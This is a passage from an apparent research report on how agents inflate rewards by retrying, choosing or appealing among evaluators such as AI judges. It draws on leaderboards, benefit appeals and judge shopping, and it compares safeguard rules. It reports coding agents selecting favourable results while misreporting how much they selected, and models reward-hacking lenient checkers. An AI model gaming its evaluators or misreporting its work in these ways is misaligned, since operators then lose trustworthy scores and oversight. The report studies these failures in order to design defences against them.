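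The payoffs do not carry over, because what benefits the sender may not benefit the receiver. In the product example, the buyer gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 3 from adopting a bad one. If the product has a 75% chance of being good, the buyer's expected gain from adopting it is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as from never adopting. Conversely, when a suspicious receiver forces the sender to reveal the whole truth, the sender gets its lowest equilibrium payoff and the receiver can make the best possible decision.

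Both models also assume that the receiver understands the sender's incentives and allows for hidden results. A standard reward model treats each recorded preference as an ordinary single answer, with no correction for hidden results. The agent therefore keeps the full benefit of its redraws, even if the operator knows exactly how many it took, unless someone builds that number into the reward model's calculations.

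## Controlled experiments with agents and AI judges

The calculations so far assume that the agent recognises which answers favour it and acts on that. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent trained with access to several evaluators learns to put the same question to one after another. The evidence is indirect and comes from simple agents that choose whom to ask, AI systems that choose among their own results, and measurements of how much AI judges' verdicts vary.

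### The child and its parents in simulation

In 2020 Armstrong and colleagues turned their example of the child and its parents into a small simulation. The agent moves around a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of its starting square and a stethoscope one step south, while the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. If it visits neither, its goal is half the banker's and half the doctor's.

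The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each move, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. They trained a second agent under the fixed default "ask the mother" and treated her answer as the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | What the first agent learns to do | Reward by its own goal | Reward by the correct goal | Second agent's reward |
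|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent has learned that its mother always says "banker", but it still walks to her and back because banking becomes its whole goal only when it hears her answer. It loses 0.4 on the detour under either goal. In the second row, it avoids both parents to keep half its goal on banking. Under the correct goal, the money is worthless and the agent only loses 0.1 on the move. In the third row, it asks its father, who is nearer, and so pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. This happens half the time and leaves it with −0.3,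 which lowers its average to 2.45.

All these figures can be calculated from the rewards, so the simulation's only new result is that a simple learner finds the strategies by itself. Because the first answer is final, the simulation tests choosing an evaluator and avoiding one, but not asking again.

### Choosing an annotator after seeing the results

AI annotators make it easy to study the choice of evaluator at scale, because researchers can run every candidate annotator on the same texts. Social scientists now often have language models label texts and then test whether one group of texts gets a label more often than another. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 such labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain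 more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They treated the human labels as correct and counted a hypothesis as having no true effect if those labels showed no significant difference.

At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. Where there was a true effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced the rate of possible false effects to 69.7%.

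A single combination of model and prompt was much less likely to produce a false effect. It did so for 26% to 33% of the hypotheses with no true effect, depending on the model. The seven best models averaged about 27% and could be combined with prompts in at least 35 ways. If these combinations had erred independently, at least one would have produced a false effect for almost every such hypothesis. The actual share was only 69.7%, which suggests that the combinations shared many of their errors and that some hypotheses gave no false effect under any of them.

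Baumann and colleagues found that limiting the combinations of models, prompts and settings that researchers can choose from, or requiring several combinations to agree, makes a wrong result harder to produce. They therefore recommend that researchers register their combinations in advance and report the results of every one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also lists switching models after seeing initial results as a choice that can bias a study.

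Registration, like naming an evaluator, prevents anyone from choosing a convenient annotator, but it doesn't make the chosen annotator accurate. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases when nobody was trying to manipulate the result.

The 94.4% is what someone could find by trying every combination, but no agent did this search. The models are also well behind current ones; GPT-4o had the lowest error rate among them.

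### AI systems that choose which results to report

More recent experiments let AI systems do the selecting. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave coding agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. By the formula for at least one approval, an agent would reach these rates by running about 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively, and reporting any significant result.

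The agents sometimes selected heavily while claiming not to, sometimes did not select, and sometimes corrected their results for the number of tests. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's account of how many answers it discarded.

The request for a compelling finding may have led agents to select results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested an explicit instruction to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. With this instruction, one agent reached a verdict in favour of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Its estimates hardly changed, and the share that were significant in the hypothesised direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The agent mainly changed its rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and the number of its conclusions that cited a rule fixed in advance fell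 from 10 of 20 to 2 of 20. Recording every estimate would not have prevented this, because the selection happened when the agent turned its estimates into a verdict.

Selection can also be built into a system's design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both run several experiments and choose one to report, possibly after seeing the test scores. In 200 trials each, Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment 78.5% of the time and The AI Scientist v2 did so 82.0% of the time. When the researchers manipulated the results, those shares fell to 43.5% and 31.5%. The researchers concluded that the systems were choosing by test performance.

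In all three studies, the agents chose among analyses or experiments, and no evaluator was involved. The studies are evidence about one of the four routes to a redraw, discarding unwelcome answers. They show that current systems do this without any training aimed at evaluators.

### Keeping the best score on a small test

Researchers can test the formulas for inflation directly when they know the true value of the selected work. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports such tests from October 2026. Small language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the outcome on 600 questions that were not used in any selection.

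The pre-registered study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school mathematics problems. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the bank queries with 16 questions, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

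The selection formula predicted the size of the first accepted changes' overstatement quite well on average:

| Selection questions | Predicted overstatement, in points | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The formula was much less accurate for single combinations of model and task. With 16 questions, it predicted 5.9 points for one combination, where the researchers observed 1.9, and 7.0 for another, where they observed 12.9. The gains from later changes were overstated by less than the formula predicts. That fits lock-in, since a lucky current version is harder to beat, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

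Correcting for the inflation did not improve the loops' choices. Loops that shrank each measured gain using results from a pilot study ended 2.1 points below loops that kept the best version. Loops that picked a winner on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the same baseline. Neither overall difference was statistically significant. Requiring a conventional significance test was too strict and lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task. Using more questions for selection raised held-out accuracy on that task but made no clear difference in mathematics.

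The same overstatement appeared in GEPA, a published tool that automatically improves a model's instructions. With 16 validation questions, its scores indicated a gain of 38.8 points on the question-sorting task, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On the bank queries, they indicated a gain of 18.8 points, but the held-out gain was 1.2.

Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, and the fresh questions did not improve the choice of version.

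These loops generate new work on each attempt, whereas an agent could send unchanged work to new evaluators, so some of what the loops select is real improvement. The experiments also marked answers by fixed rules. A judge that varied between runs would add noise and probably more inflation.

### How much improvement a judge can select

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the real gain from having an AI judge pick the best of four responses. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and Llama models wrote four responses to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data.

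The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the response with the highest score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor responses from every model, and the judge's scores reflected this, but that doesn't help it choose among four responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. For normally distributed scores, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals this correlation, so selection should capture about 27%. Ties probably explain part of the remaining shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores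 to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

On 7,000 pairs of responses, choosing by GPT-5's separate scores achieved 21.1% of the possible gain from picking the better response, while asking it directly which was better achieved 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which raised both figures. The advantage of direct comparison was less consistent when the judge had to choose among four responses.

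An operator who checks only the overall correlation can therefore badly overestimate how much an agent's work improves when the agent submits the highest-scoring of several attempts. Landesberg tested one round of selection with a fixed judge, but training against the judge could make the problem worse.

### How often AI judges change their verdicts

Under the same-evaluator rule, an agent can exploit only the judge's own inconsistency, and strong recent judges show little of it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran judges repeatedly on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. A single run matched the judge's own majority verdict 98.9% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 93.9% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

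Changing the order of the two responses reversed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 38.0% of the comparisons, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that controls how a weak judge such as GPT-4o-mini sees its work can therefore gain much more by changing the order of the responses than by asking the same question again.

Other measurements show less consistency. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges, a Qwen 3 model, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench. Its agreement with itself was 0.563 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* measured 0.992 for a model of the same family on the same benchmark. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up the judge, so an operator would have to measure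 consistency in its own setup.

Averages also hide the questions where an agent has most to gain. In Yagubyan's data, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate for the median question was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. For each model, 8 of the 29 questions had a rate above 20%, and at least 8 always produced the same verdict. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

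A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores agreed less with human ratings. Choosing LLaMA as the judge would have reduced what an agent could gain by requesting another score, but it would also have made the scores less accurate.

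An agent can also contest a refusal instead of repeating its question. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers reconsider refusals after a follow-up.

### How much AI judges have in common

When a retry goes to a different judge, the agent's gain also depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise, which for k judges is

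k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For the nine judges this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Two other sets of sentences and a test comparing pairs of chatbot responses gave similar results, with between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

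The figure of two effective votes describes an average of all nine votes. An agent that can pick one verdict gains more from the panel, about as much as from three to five independent judges, because it can use every disagreement. All nine judges were right on 29% of the items, so at least one was wrong on the other 71%, while a typical judge was wrong on only 32%. An agent that benefited from a wrong verdict could therefore find one more than twice as often by consulting all nine judges as by consulting one, and about as often as with three independent judges. With three possible answers, though, the wrong verdict might not be the one the agent wanted. For normally distributed scores with the same correlation, picking the highest of nine would gain as much as picking the highest of five independent ones.

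AI judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores for scientific papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. An agent that could replace a human reviewer with an AI one would gain about 2 or 3 points on average, even without a redraw.

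### What training teaches an agent to exploit

The remaining question is whether training would lead an agent to use these opportunities. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or an AI judge checks each answer and the training algorithm reinforces those that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. Mistakes that depend on some feature of the answer are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that feature.

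In one experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's rate of correct answers on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, the model learned to exploit a judge's tendency to approve answers with a typical opening for reasoning, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

If an agent chooses its evaluator, the evaluator's identity could have the same effect as the word "python". If the evaluator is assigned at random, a lenient evaluator's errors look random to the agent, so it has nothing to learn from them. This supports random assignment only by analogy, because the models in these studies changed their answers but could not change their evaluators.

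Redraws weaken that protection. The agent still can't make any one draw produce a lenient evaluator, but it can ask again after a refusal, and training will reinforce this if it leads to higher rewards. It is uncertain how readily an agent would learn to do this. In the same series of experiments as the "python" test, the model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time its trigger appeared, so an unreliable benefit may be too weak a signal. Redraws are similarly unreliable when few evaluators would approve, though an agent with many attempts per question would see them succeed more often.

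Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for agents that carry out long tasks, but no study that trained an agent against such a checker. The conference program that Freedman and colleagues built chooses whom to ask, but it is not rewarded for favorable answers. A direct test would train an agent on a reward that depends on the answers of evaluators who differ, and would allow the agent to ask again. None of these experiments has combined all of these features.

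## What happens in leaderboards, courts and benefit systems

People and companies had a stake in evaluators' answers long before AI agents did, and some institutions assign evaluators at random or nearly so. Records from these institutions show what happens when the party being judged can discard a result, appeal, wait or start again. None of the records comes from a controlled experiment on redraws, so each result has more than one possible explanation.

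### Discarding results on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, the site shows answers from two anonymous models, and the visitor picks the better one. The site chooses the pairs, so a company can't steer its model towards generous voters. The site then converts the votes into scores with the same formula that RLHF uses, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

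A company could still choose among results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish a score only for the version they released. To count these versions, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 on a separate image leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They attributed 10 on the main leaderboard to Google. The counts are approximate because the models' answers can be wrong and the researchers could not identify who made another 14.

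Part of the gain from publishing the best of 27 scores is real improvement, and part is luck with the voters. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues give the standard deviation of a score's error as about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 normal draws averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so 27 identical versions would produce a top score about 12.7 points too high. If the versions differ, the formula that separates real gains from inflation gives the following results.

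| Standard deviation of true quality among 27 versions, in points | Average gain in published score | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The more the versions differ, the more the company gains and the smaller the share of that gain due to luck. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the versions differed. Singh and colleagues use a difference of 20 points as an example in their appendix, and in their main simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives 100 points for ten versions.) If each version had 3,000 votes, less than 3 of those 50 points would be due to luck.

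The paper calls the whole gain a bias and warns that more votes would not remove it. That fairly describes the advantage over a competitor who submits only one version, but the part of the gain that survives unlimited votes exists because voters really prefer the chosen version. LMArena makes this argument in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, adding that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It also objects that the researchers chose the spread in the simulation arbitrarily, and it puts the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The researchers' formula gives 17.7 points for 50 identical versions, but it uses an approximation that is too high for so few draws, and the exact normal value is about 14. The two sides therefore disagree much less about the size of luck's effect than about whether choosing the best version is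 a legitimate advantage.

The researchers also tested the effect of luck on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. If those are 95% margins, chance would separate two identical models by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The test shows that chance alone can move a model several places, but a single pair can't measure the average gain from picking the luckier copy.

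Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so some of it is probably a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions. Both had been strong candidates for release in internal tests. A company that could test only one would have had to guess which one voters would prefer.

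Both sides had a stake in this dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own product. They also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could test several. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company may test as many versions as the site has capacity for. If every company tested the same number of versions, with a similar spread of scores, private testing would raise all the scores but change the ranking less than unequal testing would.

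The version of a model that voters prefer may also differ from the one people can use. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters. They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. More votes on the customized model would have made its score more precise, but would not have shown how the downloadable version performed.

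Repeated testing also shows a company what the voters ask. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a language model with different amounts of data from the site. On 500 prompts from the site, the copy trained without this data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained with 70% site data did so 49.9% of the time. The site data did not improve accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge decided the comparisons with Llama, so they don't show how much the data would improve a model's standing with human voters.

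The operators changed some of their rules but kept private testing. In their reply, they planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model that was tested anonymously and then released stays preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". Companies may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, but they cannot stop the testing of a public model once it has begun or prevent publication of its score.

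New votes remove luck from the score because nobody used them to select the model. If the site pools old and new votes, the remaining luck is the original amount times the old votes' share of the total. After 3,000 old and 2,000 new votes, an excess of 12.7 points would fall to 7.6. The gain from choosing the version that voters like best would remain in full.

### Inflated winners on ordinary benchmarks

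A leaderboard can overstate how good its winner is even if every company submits one model and hides nothing, because readers select the winner themselves by looking at the top of the list. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the full number of tasks.

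| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Estimated inflation, in points | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 500 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 of 63 |

The leading group contains the models that the benchmark can't clearly separate from the winner. Inflation tends to be larger when there are few tasks and many close competitors. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.90 points of inflation estimated for the leaders in February 2026. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

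To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Their correction removed most of the inflation in the winner's score, reducing the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

In this study, the noise comes from which tasks happen to be in a benchmark. The researchers took all the recorded judgements as given, so the estimates include no noise from evaluators. They also left out selective reporting. A company that ran an inconsistent AI judge several times, or published only its best version, would inflate these figures further.

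### Appeals and new applications for disability benefits

Applicants for disability insurance in the United States can contest a refusal for years. A review board first examines the claim. A refused applicant can ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within a government agency. The applicant can then take the case to an appeals council and the federal courts. An applicant can also give up the appeal and apply again.

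French and Song (2012), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, followed 1.78 million cases that reached one of 1,497 judges in the 1990s. Each hearing office gave the oldest waiting case to the next free judge, so applicants could not choose their judge and judges could not choose their cases. Consistent with this, applicants' age, health, earnings and other characteristics explained 3.9% of the variation in decisions but only 0.02% of the variation in how lenient the assigned judges were. An applicant's chances still depended on the judge, since approval rates among judges in the same office had a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points.

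Applicants could sometimes get a different judge even before a ruling. An applicant who missed a hearing might be assigned another judge. In remote areas, an applicant could refuse a video hearing and insist that the judge attend in person, and some judges would not travel. This can't have changed the judge in many cases, because the judge first assigned decided 96% of them.

Redraws after a ruling were much more common. Among applicants refused by a judge, 35% had benefits within three years, half within five, and over 60% within ten. French and Song repeat the ten-year figure in their 2014 published version. Few of these applicants won through higher levels of appeal. Among everyone who originally applied, fewer than 2% won at the appeals council or in federal court, while 7% won through a new application, which restarts the process and may lead to a different judge.

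Almost all of these retries follow refusals. Refused applicants have a strong reason to continue, since benefits are worth about $200,000 over a typical recipient's lifetime. Approvals are rarely reversed. In 2007, only 0.3% of recipients lost their benefits because a review found them medically able to work. Such a system should approve more people over time. Judges approved 64.5% of applicants, and 76.9% had benefits three years after their case went to a judge. The earlier formula for one-sided appeals would give the same increase if 54% of refused applicants received one new, independent ruling.

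The rulings were not really independent, however, and time had passed between them. Three other explanations could account for many of the later approvals:

- **Worsening health:** an applicant who could work at the first hearing may be unable to work five years later.
- **Ageing:** the rules become more generous with age. An unskilled worker without a high-school education who can manage only sedentary work counts as disabled from the age of 55, while a similar younger worker may not.
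- **Corrected mistakes:** the first judge may have been wrong, and a later one right.

Random assignment helps separate the judge's influence from the applicant's condition, because strict and lenient judges see similar applicants. French and Song looked at borderline applicants, whose result depended on which judge they had. Among those who still had no benefits after three years, 42% of those assigned a strict judge received them by the tenth year, compared with 38% of those assigned a lenient one. They infer that strict judges delay benefits more than they deny them. The difference is small, though, and most of the support for their conclusion comes from the high rate of eventual success in both groups.

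Getting a first judge whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised an applicant's chance of having benefits three years later by 7.6 points. According to French and Song, the effect is smaller than 10 points mainly because many refused applicants later succeed. The first judge's influence on who received benefits therefore shrank over time but remained considerable. Applicants who got a strict judge could also lose years of income, even if they eventually won.

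Whether this is a failure depends on how often first refusals were right. Repeated applications bring benefits to people who should not have them when the refusal was right, but correct the mistake, as appeals are meant to, when it was wrong. The records don't show how often each happened, because they contain judges' decisions and applicants' diagnoses but no independent measure of who was unable to work.

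Applicants also could not work while they appealed, and the researchers' model treats each appeal as a choice between working, giving up, and staying out of work to get a new judge. Even so, 40% of those refused by a judge were still appealing or applying again three years later. People who thought their chances were good, or who had little prospect of a job, had more reason to continue, so the success rate among those who persisted doesn't show how those who gave up would have done.

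### Waiting for a lenient judge in South Carolina

In South Carolina, defendants could choose their judge by putting off a guilty plea until a lenient judge arrived. The state's 50 trial judges travelled among its 46 counties. In the year from July 2000, the average county had 13 different judges, who typically stayed for a week at a time. More than 98% of sentences followed a guilty plea.

Hester (2017), in *Judicial Rotation As Centripetal Force*, learned how this worked by interviewing 13 of the state's trial judges. Defendants waited for judges known for light sentences, whom the courts called plea judges. Other judges then moved towards the plea judges' standards, because a court works faster when defendants are willing to plead. The earlier calculations assumed the pool's average was constant, but here the redraws also changed the evaluators by putting pressure on strict judges to become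 more lenient.

The court records don't show which judges a defendant had passed over, so nobody can measure the effect of waiting directly. Ata, Hester and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Judicial Rotation on Criminal Sentencing*, estimated it with a mathematical model based on about 17,000 sentences. Some defendants receive no prison time, whichever judge they have. For the others, the model works as follows:

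1. Each defendant has an expected sentence from going to trial, plus a cost of going through the trial, which the model measures in months of prison.
2. Each judge has a longest sentence that he or she would approve for a case of that seriousness, and a shortest one.
3. The prosecutor offers the longest sentence that both the defendant and the judge will accept. That is either the defendant's total from step 1 or the judge's maximum, whichever is lower. If the defendant's total is below the judge's minimum, no deal is possible and the case goes to trial.
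4. The defendant looks at the judges who will visit the county within a certain number of weeks and still have room for the case. He chooses the one who offers the lowest expected sentence, counting each week of waiting as a tenth of a month in prison.

In the conditions the researchers tested, letting defendants wait longer and having judges travel more reduced the average prison sentence by at most about 10%. Each change had little effect without the other, because defendants benefit only if they can wait until a different judge visits. Crowded courts weakened the effect because lenient judges' schedules filled up first.

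The judge made no difference to most defendants' sentences. In the researchers' main scenario, the defendant's total from step 1 set 84.5% of sentences, the judge's maximum set 9.2%, and the remaining cases went to trial. About 90% of defendants would have received the same sentence from the most lenient judge as from the harshest. The small average effect therefore reflects a large reduction for a few defendants and no change for most.

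This is also the main reason the spread of sentences fell along with the average. A lenient judge's maximum affects only defendants who would otherwise accept a longer sentence, and they are usually the ones facing long sentences. Suppose four defendants would receive 10, 20, 30 and 120 months, and a lenient judge approves at most 90. Only the longest sentence changes, so the average falls from 45 to 37.5 months and the standard deviation falls from 44 to 31.

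Selection narrows the spread in another way. When defendants can't choose their judge, one may get a lenient judge while a similar defendant gets a harsh one. If both can wait for a lenient judge, they tend to get the same few judges. An agent's best scores also cluster if the errors are normally distributed.

The researchers also simulated an extreme case in which every defendant could reach every judge and every judge could take any number of cases. The average sentence was 43.8 months. The same defendants would have averaged 51.6 months overall, 62.0 before the harshest judge, and 44.6 before the most lenient. The simulated average was slightly lower than even the most lenient judge's, probably because no single judge was the most lenient for every kind of case.

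Ata and colleagues call their model a caricature and warn against treating its numbers as predictions. When they used the real court calendar and let defendants wait up to four weeks, the model gave an average sentence of 50.3 months, compared with the actual 54.3. The gap may be partly due to the model's assumption that every defendant looks for a lenient judge, which Chicago Booth points out in its summary of the research. The model also leaves out how judges influenced each other's standards. Sentences varied less between counties in South Carolina than in most states with formal sentencing guidelines, and travelling judges could have produced much of this consistency by spreading common norms, even if no defendant had waited for a lenient judge.

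Shorter and more even sentences may be a good thing, unlike an agent's inflated scores. The researchers suggest that giving defendants more choice of judge could reduce imprisonment and make sentencing fairer, but warn that choice within large cities could widen the gap between those cities and rural counties with a single harsh judge. Their argument depends on a view about which sentences are too long. The model can only predict how far defendants' choices would move sentences towards the lenient judges' standards.

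### Starting again in Alabama

A party that can't wait for a different judge may file a new case to try to get one. In April 2022, two groups of lawyers challenged an Alabama law that banned certain gender-transition treatments for minors. After both cases went to the federal judge Liles Burke, the groups dismissed them. Days later, one group filed a new case with different plaintiffs in another federal district, and the courts reassigned that case to Burke too.

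The reassignment had the effect of a same-evaluator rule, since the new filing did not get the lawyers a different judge. They may also have been wrong about Burke, who temporarily blocked much of the law the following month, as they had asked.

A panel of three federal judges investigated and found that lawyers had tried to avoid Burke. The lawyers argued that federal rules let plaintiffs dismiss a case that early without giving a reason. In February 2025 Burke sanctioned three of them, and they appealed.

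Returning the case to the same judge removed the advantage of refiling within weeks, whatever the lawyers had intended. People also drop and refile lawsuits for ordinary reasons, such as finding plaintiffs with a stronger claim, so punishing the lawyers required an inquiry into their motives that took almost three years. One case can't show how often refiling succeeds, and cases that attract an investigation are unlikely to be typical.

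### From people and companies to an optimizing agent

In these cases, companies, benefit applicants, defendants and lawyers could not simply choose their evaluators, but they all found ways to get another result without being trained to seek one. An agent trained to obtain favourable answers would have at least as much reason to look for such ways, but experiments are needed to show whether it would find and use them.

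The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI agents and judges. A refused benefit applicant may spend years out of work for one more decision, while an agent may be able to ask an AI judge again in seconds. More draws alone would not make the gain enormous if scores are normally distributed. A company with 270 identical versions on Chatbot Arena would gain about 18 points from luck, compared with 12.7 for 27 versions. Professional discipline also restrains lawyers, and there might be no equivalent for an agent.

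Outside observers usually see only the results that survive selection. Singh and colleagues could count private versions but not see their scores, and Ata and colleagues knew which judge each defendant had chosen but not which ones the defendant had avoided. The disability records are unusual because they include each applicant's refusals as well as approvals. An operator can keep equally complete records of an agent's questions if every question passes through a system the operator controls.

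Even complete records would not show what difference the right to try again made, because applicants chose whether to use it, and those who did differed from those who didn't. The random assignment of judges makes it possible to estimate only the first judge's effect. Measuring the effect of retries would require granting them at random, which none of these institutions did. An operator could let an agent ask again on a randomly chosen half of its questions and compare the answers that reach the learner.

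## Rules that preserve the guarantee, and what they cost

An operator can keep the guarantee of a random draw by forbidding redraws, but then every mistaken refusal is final. A better rule would give good work another chance without letting the agent choose among answers.

### What a second chance is worth

Suppose evaluators independently approve good work with probability 0.8 and bad work with probability 0.1. If retries are banned, a fifth of good work is never approved.

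| Rule | Good work approved | Bad work approved | Average number of evaluators (good work, bad work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, no retries | 80% | 10% | 1, 1 |
| Up to three attempts, any approval is enough | 99.2% | 27.1% | 1.2, 2.7 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 2.3, 2.2 |
| One evaluator, but two more can overturn a refusal if both approve | 92.8% | 10.9% | 1.4, 2.0 |

Letting any approval count gets nearly all the good work approved but almost triples the approval rate for bad work. If half of all submissions are bad, 21% of what passes under this rule is bad, compared with 11% under a single ruling. A majority of three approves more good work and less bad work than a single ruling does, and it brings that share down to 3%, because the refusals count too. The rule in the last row is a compromise that needs few extra evaluations. It approves most wrongly refused work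 and lets through little extra bad work, since two new evaluators must both approve an appeal.

These figures depend on evaluators making errors independently. If every evaluator approves the same tenth of bad work and rejects the rest, all four rules approve 10% of bad work.

### Rules about who answers and how often

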